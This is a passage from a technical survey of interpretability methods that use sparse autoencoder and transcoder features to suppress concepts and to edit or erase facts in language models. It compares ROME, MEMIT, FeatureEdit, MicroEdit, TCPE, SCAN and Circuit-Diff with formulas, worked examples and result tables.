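The interventions so far either change a feature or leave it alone. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested an intermediate approach that takes into account how strongly the feature is active. They tried to stop Gemma-2-2B from recognising one class of text, such as a news topic or part of speech, without harming its recognition of the others.

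Full masking ablates the features most active on the target class. Their own method of partial suppression estimates how likely each activation is to come from that class. If $p(x \mid c)$ is the probability density of activation *x* on texts of class *c*, and all *k* classes are equally common, that likelihood is

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x \mid c)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} p(x \mid c_m)},$$

and the method changes *x* to $(1 - \pi(x))\,x$. Suppose a feature has activation 5, with a density of 0.08 on sports news and a total of 0.02 on the other topics. Then π is 0.8, and the method lowers the activation to 1. An activation that is typical only of business news stays almost as it was. Values far from the target class's average also stay unchanged, because the estimates are unreliable there.

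The score in the next table is the drop in accuracy on the target class minus the average drop on the other classes, so higher is better. The last two columns show the increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text. The SAE has about 65,000 features, with 93 active on average.

| Dataset | Partial, original activations | Partial, SAE | Full, SAE | Perplexity increase, partial, SAE | Perplexity increase, full, SAE |
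|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| News topics | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Emotions | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.1 | 5.5 |
| Encyclopaedia topics | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.1 | 3.9 |
| Named entities | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 3.0 |

Partial suppression worked better on SAE features than on the original activations in 38 of 40 comparisons. Full masking worked better on SAE features in only 19 of 40. These comparisons also included the model's confidence and SAEs of other sizes. On news topics, the two methods had the same accuracy score, but full masking reduced the model's confidence in the right answer about equally for every topic. A broad SAE feature can therefore still be useful for a narrow edit if different classes activate it to different degrees.

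Applying this to the capital of France would require a capital-city feature that activates differently on France than on Germany and Kazakhstan. Fereidouni and colleagues did not test single entities, and their method only removes information.

### Other entities and other explanations

Broad features are only one of several possible causes of a low score in any of these tests. The reconstruction may have lost the fact, or the researcher may have selected the wrong features. Comparing results from reconstruction alone, a learned mask and a method such as DAS helps narrow down the cause, but few studies report all three for each SAE.

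A high score is also ambiguous because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, changing a few important features can alter an answer even when many others carry the same information. In some of their other tests, they therefore set features to zero and check whether the information is gone. In one, they trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, then checked whether removing gender features made it classify by profession alone. Matryoshka SAEs did best on this test in Gemma-2-2B but showed no advantage in Pythia-160M.

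RAVEL also tests only part of what editing a fact requires. It checks the new answer and the entity's other attributes, and one version of the dataset holds out some prompt templates to test rephrasing. It does not check whether other entities keep their facts while the edit is on. The intervention acts only on the prompt about Paris, so it can't change answers about Berlin, whatever the features represent. Suppose a set of features encoded the country of any city and nothing else. It could get a perfect score, because copying Tokyo's values would change Paris's country to Japan and leave its language as French. But if those features stayed fixed at Tokyo's values while the model answered a question about Berlin, the model would probably place Berlin in Japan too.

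## Editing weights with the help of sparse features

A change to a model's weights affects every later prompt. If someone edits the weights so that the model names Rome as the capital of France, the edit is still there when the model answers a question about Berlin. ROME and MEMIT, two well-known methods for such edits, change the weights that follow ordinary MLP neurons. Since 2025, several groups have used SAE or transcoder features to narrow what an edit changes.

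### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

Meng and colleagues introduced ROME together with CounterFact. ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, *W*, as a memory that turns keys into values. A key *k* is the list of neuron activations in the MLP's middle stage, and the value *Wk* is the MLP's output. Moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome takes three steps:

1. Run the model on "Eiffel Tower" after several random opening texts, and average the neuron activations at the last token of the name. The average is the key $k^*$.
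2. Search for a vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when added to the MLP's output at that token. The output plus this vector is the new value $v^*$.
3. Change *W* so that $k^*$ produces $v^*$.

The third step uses the formula

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*},$$

where *C* is a matrix that records how the neurons vary together on ordinary text. Multiplying $W'$ by $k^*$ gives exactly $v^*$. For any other key *k*, the output moves in the same direction, $v^* - Wk^*$, by a fraction

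$$r = \frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}$$

of the full distance. Because the added matrix can move the output along only one direction, it has rank one, which gives ROME its name (Rank-One Model Editing). If *r* is 0.1 for the Louvre, the edit moves the output for the Louvre a tenth as far as the output for the Eiffel Tower.

A rephrased question about the Eiffel Tower produces nearly the same key, so *r* is close to 1 and the edit still applies. But "The Eiffel Tower is made of" also produces this key, because the model hasn't processed "is made of" at the last token of the name. The edit therefore changes the MLP's output there by almost the full amount. Whether the model still answers "iron" depends on how the later layers use the new value.

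MEMIT, the successor to ROME, spreads the change over several layers and can write many facts in one batch. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) applied it to layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, a range they chose with tracing experiments like those of Meng and colleagues. They note the known problem that tracing does not reliably identify the best layer to edit.

CounterFact tests the result with the rephrasings and neighbouring subjects described earlier. The Louvre, for example, is a neighbour of the Eiffel Tower and should stay in Paris. Researchers often combine the success rates for the original prompt, the rephrasings and the neighbours in a harmonic mean, because a single low score reduces it sharply. Rates of 100%, 90% and 40% have an ordinary average of 77% but a harmonic mean of 65%.

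### The case for sparse features

ROME's side effects depend on *r*, which tends to be larger when two prompts activate the same neurons. In *MicroEdit*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found overlaps of up to 18% between the neurons active on unrelated statements, such as one about potassium in bananas and one about the Sun revolving around the Earth. If the keys were lists of sparse features instead, unrelated facts would share few active features, and *r* would be close to zero.

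Related facts are harder to separate. Suppose that each prompt activates exactly two features, both at strength 1, and that *C* makes no difference. An edit to the capital of France then has these effects:

| Prompt | Active features | Fraction of the change, *r* |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | capital, France | 1 |
| The capital of Germany | capital, Germany | 0.5 |
| The official language of France | language, France | 0.5 |
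| The inventor of the telephone | inventor, telephone | 0 |

With sparse keys, the edit doesn't affect the fact about the telephone at all, but it still affects the two neighbouring facts, which come from the same row and column of facts as in the earlier counting argument. Only a feature for the combination of France and capital would prevent this.

The published evidence for narrow features mostly concerns differences between broad topics. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the SAE features linked to facts of five relations, including official languages and employers, by raising the share of such facts in the input from 0% to 100%. The features' activations rose steadily, while the neurons linked to the same facts were active even at 0%. This shows that features distinguish some kinds of fact from others, but not that they distinguish France's official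 language from Germany's. Chen and colleagues considered single facts unreliable for this test, because each activates so few features that two facts could look separate by chance.

### FeatureEdit

Chen and colleagues built FeatureEdit to erase private information from Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first finetuned the models on 1,500 invented facts, such as a person's Social Security number, with six wordings of each query. FeatureEdit selects the SAE features whose activation on a query is more than 30% of the highest activation. It uses the SAE's decoder to turn each selected feature into a pattern over the MLP's neurons, then sets weights in the MLP's second matrix to zero wherever the pattern is strong.

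Chen and colleagues describe this as removing individual weights instead of a neuron's whole column, but their formula uses the same index for the feature and the matrix row, so it is unclear exactly which weights the method removes.

For comparison, they used an earlier method to find neurons linked to each fact and set all of those neurons' output weights to zero. The scores are approximate.

| Measure | FeatureEdit | Neurons |
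|---|---|---|
| Private answer gone, original wording | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Private answer gone, other wordings | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| Unrelated queries answered correctly | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Relative increase in perplexity | 0.1 | 0.3 |

FeatureEdit did better than neuron editing on every measure, but neuron editing was a weak baseline. The models answered only about a fifth of unrelated queries correctly after the neuron edits, and still only about seven in ten after FeatureEdit. The experiment did not include ROME or MEMIT, so it doesn't show whether SAE features improve on the usual editing methods.

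### MicroEdit

MicroEdit leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues inserted a pretrained SAE into a late layer of LLaMA-3-8B or Mistral-7B. For each edit, they selected the most active features (192 for LLaMA and 400 for Mistral) and trained only those features' decoder vectors until the model gave the new answer. The altered SAE then stays in the model as an extra component.

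An SAE does not reconstruct activations perfectly, so sending every prompt through it would damage unrelated answers. MicroEdit therefore uses the SAE's output only when its average squared distance from the original activation is below a threshold. Training lowers this distance for edited prompts, so most of them fall below the threshold while most other prompts do not.

Wang and colleagues tested sequences of edits on ZsRE, a question-answering dataset. The next table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B. Each cell lists the scores for the edited question, a rephrasing and an unrelated question.

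| Method | After 1 edit | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.88 / 0.69 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GRACE | 0.90 / 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.39 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.61 / 0.57 / 1.00 |
| MicroEdit | 1.00 / 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.87 / 0.65 / 1.00 |

For a single edit, ROME was about as good as MicroEdit and slightly better on rephrasings. On Mistral, MicroEdit scored only 0.68 on rephrasings after one edit, compared with 0.83 for ROME and 0.97 for WISE. MicroEdit's advantage over ROME and MEMIT appears after many edits in a row, when those two methods have ruined the model. GRACE and WISE, which keep edits in separate memories, also avoid this damage. After 10,000 edits, MicroEdit's scores had fallen to 0.72 on edited questions and 0.47 on rephrasings.

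Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method, one at a time, and repeated the test with 1,000 edits:

| Version | Edited question | Rephrasing | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.87 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| No switch | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| No training to lower the distance | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| No limit on active features | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Without the switch, a third of the unrelated answers changed. The perfect score for unrelated questions therefore comes from bypassing the SAE, and is only weak evidence of how narrow its features are. The threshold also involves a trade-off. In a separate comparison, raising it from 0.55 to 0.75 lowered the score for unrelated questions from 0.97 to 0.73, and lowering it to 0.35 reduced the score for edited questions from 0.86 to 0.71.

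These unrelated questions are an easier test than a second question about the same subject. After an edit to the capital of France, a question about France's official language might be similar enough to trigger the switch.

### TCPE

In *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026) replaced one MLP in the middle of CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, a model for writing code, with a transcoder. They then applied ROME's formula to the transcoder, using its decoder as *W*. Their method, TCPE, computes the rank-one update but applies it only to the decoder vectors of features whose activation in the key is above a threshold.

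They also evaluated TCPE on CounterFact and ZsRE, but their main experiment was translating 600 functions from Java into D, a much rarer programming language. Ten unit tests check each translation. The edits target the four most common types of error, such as assigning a string's length to a variable of the wrong type. On that error, 57 of the transcoder's 16,384 features were active. The strongest of them responded to tokens such as "str" and "string", which are common in code unrelated to the error. An edit targeting one type of error thus uses features for broad programming concepts.

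The table gives percentages. "Others unchanged" is the share of functions without a target error whose outcome stayed in the same category.

| Method | Target errors fixed | Others unchanged | Correct translations broken | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 29.8 | 76.5 | 16.2 | 57.5 | 57.3 |
| MEMIT | 7.1 | 73.0 | 22.3 | 57.5 | 47.2 |
| FiNE | 29.1 | 81.9 | 13.6 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
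| LoRA | 29.1 | 82.6 | 10.4 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| Examples in the prompt | 12.1 | 90.2 | 2.6 | 57.5 | 61.3 |
| TCPE, 11,008 features | 30.6 | 83.0 | 6.1 | 57.8 | 63.0 |
| TCPE, 16,384 features | 32.9 | 82.2 | 6.9 | 58.3 | 64.0 |
| TCPE, 32,768 features | 31.7 | 88.5 | 5.7 | 58.2 | 64.0 |

FiNE edits selected neurons in the ordinary MLP, and LoRA is a light form of finetuning. TCPE fixed slightly more of the target errors than ROME and broke fewer than half as many correct translations. About six percentage points of the overall improvement from 57.5% to 64.0% came from the edits, and the rest came from installing the transcoder.

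Even that figure is probably optimistic, because Xue and colleagues tried eight activation thresholds for each of the two larger transcoders. The table gives results for the threshold with the highest accuracy on these same functions. When they updated every active feature, accuracy was 61.8% with 16,384 features and 61.5% with 32,768. Putting a few examples in the prompt, which changes no weights, works about as well.

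### SCAN

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, used attribution graphs to choose which features to edit. For each fact, they traced how transcoder features contribute to the old answer and removed the nodes with little influence. From the features that remained, they selected those active on the last token of the subject. They then trained new decoder vectors for these features to make the new answer more likely. If $z_u$ is the activation of feature *u*, and $d_u$ and $d_u'$ are its old and new decoder vectors, SCAN adds

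$$\sum_u z_u\,(d_u' - d_u)$$

to the model's activation. As with MicroEdit, the edit is in an added component, and the model's original weights do not change.

SCAN also applies an edit only under a condition. It stores the set of edited features *A*, finds the set of influential features *B* for each new prompt, and compares them with

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

If each set has ten features and the sets share six, *J* is 6/14, or about 0.43. The edit applies only if *J* is above a threshold. For an edit to the capital of France, the threshold would have to separate rephrasings of the original prompt from questions about the language of France, even though all of these prompts activate features for France. The comparison also requires an attribution graph for each new prompt, which is a lot of computation for an ordinary question.

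Liu and colleagues tested SCAN on Gemma2-2B, Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, using CounterFact, ZsRE and WikiFactDiff, another dataset of facts to edit. They describe SCAN's scores after 1,000 consecutive edits as near-perfect for edited questions, rephrasings and specificity. SCAN did better than MEMIT and five other methods, including GRACE and the newer AlphaEdit, on almost every measure. It also preserved the models' performance on tests of general knowledge and mathematics after 3,000 edits, while other methods gradually damaged the models.

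In the graphs for Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B, about half of the selected features were on the last token of the prompt, and over 75% were on either that token or the last token of the subject. SCAN edits only the features on the subject, so a successful edit leaves many of the features involved in the old answer unchanged.

### Narrow features or smaller changes

Besides using sparse features, the four methods change fewer weights than ROME and MEMIT, and MicroEdit and SCAN also switch the edit off for most prompts. Any of these differences could make the edits more specific.

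Removing MicroEdit's switch lowers the score for unrelated questions from 1.00 to 0.67, so the switch clearly contributes. Removing the limit on active features makes edits fail, which suggests that keeping changes small matters too. But the SAE was trained with a fixed number of active features, and the switch is harder to control without the limit, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of changing fewer weights.

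The comparison with FiNE is more informative because FiNE also changes a small set of units, but uses ordinary neurons. FiNE left 81.9% of the other functions unchanged, almost the same as TCPE with 16,384 features, so on this measure changing fewer neurons worked about as well as using transcoder features. But FiNE broke about twice as many correct translations, so the transcoder seems to offer some further benefit. Part of this gap could come from differences in how the two methods choose their units and compute their updates.

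The smallest transcoder did nearly as well as the larger ones, even though it has only as many features as the MLP it replaces has neurons, so having more features than neurons was not essential. If narrow features were the main reason for TCPE's success, feature splitting should have given the larger dictionaries a clear advantage. The largest did leave more of the other functions unchanged, but its final accuracy was no higher than the middle one's.

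Xue and colleagues also tried updating only the inactive features, more than 16,000 of them, which fixed just 1.4% of the target errors. They take this as evidence that the active features carry the relevant knowledge. However, a feature with zero activation adds nothing to the transcoder's output, whatever its decoder vector is. Changing these vectors could hardly affect the target errors, so the result is weak evidence about what the active features represent.

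Sparse units seem to help, but these results don't show that they help because each is specific to one fact. A direct test would repeat the edits with a dictionary of random directions, as Korznikov and colleagues did with RAVEL. If the random dictionary worked equally well, the number of units changed would matter more than what they represent.

### Erasing a fact and replacing it

FeatureEdit only has to stop the model from giving its old answer, while ROME and the other methods have to make it give a particular new one. Erasing is easier in one respect because, as in the swaps between US states, even random features often remove the old answer. A model that output only random words would score perfectly on erasure, so FeatureEdit's success rate of about 0.8 should be weighed against the three in ten unrelated queries that the model got wrong.

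Removing a fact for every wording of a query is harder. The neuron edits removed the private answer for about 65% of the original queries but only about 25% of the rephrased ones, so the information was still in the model. An edit like ROME's may have an advantage over erasure, because a new value that strongly promotes "Rome" can outweigh whatever remains of "Paris", while an erasure has to deal with each remaining route to the old answer.

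Ablation results can make erasure look easier than it is. Chen and colleagues found that ablating a single SAE feature lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 60%, roughly three times the effect of ablating a single neuron. But they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and compared the result with the original model, so some of the drop may come from reconstruction error, which neuron ablation doesn't introduce.

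No one seems to have run a controlled comparison between erasing and replacing the same facts with the same features. The closest evidence comes from Friedman and Song, who measured how much features could lower an old answer and raise a new one.

### Using an edit to find features

Friedman and Song made edits with MEMIT and recorded which features changed, whereas the usual approach is to use features to choose an edit. They used Gemma-2-2B and an open CLT with 426,000 features. For each fact, they drew one attribution graph of the original model and another of the edited model, using the same prompt and CLT for both.

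If a feature's activation at some token is $a_0$ before the edit and $a_1$ after it, the relative change is

$$\delta = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{\max(a_0, a_1)}.$$

A feature that starts firing after the edit has δ = 1, and one that stops firing has δ = −1. If the activation rises from 2 to 3, δ is 1/3. To rank the features, Friedman and Song multiplied the size of δ by the change between the feature's influence on the old answer in the original model and its influence on the new answer in the edited model.

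Across 500 CounterFact edits, this first comparison marked far too many features. In the edited prompt's graph, 94.4% of feature nodes counted as newly active, and 27.2% of the nodes in the original graph had disappeared. If both figures described a single edit, the edited graph would have about 13 times as many feature nodes as the original. One new fact is unlikely to require so many. More plausibly, MEMIT produces activations unlike those the CLT was trained on, and many features fire in response.

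To filter out these effects, Friedman and Song measured how much activations change on neighbourhood prompts, where the answer should stay the same. They kept only features whose change was larger than 99% of those measured on these prompts. After filtering, 14.0% of the edited graph counted as newly active and 3.2% of the original graph as gone. The remaining features were two to three times as common among the most influential nodes as in the whole graph, whereas before filtering, the changed features had been less common among those nodes than expected by chance.

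### What changes when the Eiffel Tower moves to Rome

Many of the highest-ranked features for the edit from Paris to Rome were broad. The labels for the examples below come from the texts that activate each feature or the tokens it promotes.

| No longer active | Newly active |
|---|---|
| the Louvre | places in Italy |
| the Grand Palais | Caesar and the Roman legions |
| the events of 1789 | Romulus and Remus |
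| Le Havre, Lyon and Nice | rival popes in Rome and Avignon |

A feature that promotes "Italy" also appeared on the last token of "Eiffel Tower", so the edit had changed how the model represented the tower before the model processed the rest of the question. This is consistent with MEMIT, which writes its change at that token. Other edits had similar effects. When Friedman and Song changed the religion associated with the Taj Mahal from Islam to Christianity, a feature that promotes "Allah" and "Shah" disappeared, and one that promotes "Protestant" and "churches" appeared.

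The edit seems to have swapped general associations with France for general associations with Rome, instead of adding a feature for the Eiffel Tower's new location. But this may not be a side effect of editing, because the same features might fire whenever Gemma is about to answer "Rome". Comparing the graph with one for a building that really is in Rome, such as the Colosseum, would help show which features are due to the edit. In either case, an editor could not use the feature for Roman legions to change Gemma's answer about where the Eiffel Tower is without also affecting its answers about Roman history.

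Some changes had nothing to do with the edited fact. One feature was among the highest-ranked in 12 of 25 edits on unrelated subjects. It had no clear meaning and fired on the subject in the layers that MEMIT changes, so it probably reflects the editing itself. By contrast, a feature for places in Paris ranked highly in four edits, all about France.

### Patching the selected features

To test whether the selected features affect the answer, Friedman and Song patched them into the unedited model on 24 CounterFact edits. They raised newly active features to promote the new answer and suppressed those that had disappeared to weaken the old one. They measured the effect in centred logits (the answer's score minus the average score of all tokens). They compared the selected features with sets of the same size, chosen only by their influence on the answer.

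| Top 5% of features | Selected by Circuit-Diff | Most influential |
|---|---|---|
| New answer, no filter | +9.98 | +5.90 |
| New answer, with filter | +8.16 | +4.94 |
| Old answer, no filter | −42.4 | −41.3 |
| Old answer, with filter | −24.8 | −35.3 |

Comparing the two graphs helped find features that promote the new answer. For suppressing the old answer, this was not clearly better than choosing the most influential features, and it was worse with the filter. Single features usually had little effect.

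Both kinds of set lowered the old answer much further than they raised the new one, which supports the idea that suppression is easier. The sizes are not strictly comparable, because the two tests used different features and ranges of strength. Friedman and Song also took each set's result at its best strength and range of layers, so one fixed setting would probably give smaller effects. These scores measure only the edited fact's old and new answers, so they do not show whether raising the features for Rome would make the model place the Louvre there too.

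The CLT is also less reliable on the prompts that matter most. Friedman and Song measured its replacement score, which is how much of the route from prompt to answer passes through its features instead of its error nodes. In 20 trials, the score fell by about 0.3 on edited and rephrased prompts but hardly changed on neighbourhood prompts. It was only 0.49 for the Eiffel Tower edit. Part of MEMIT's edit is therefore probably in the error nodes, where no feature can represent it.

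Finetuning the CLT on the edited model with Wikipedia text barely restored its replacement score. A single edit had so little effect on ordinary text that training stopped after about 181,000 tokens.
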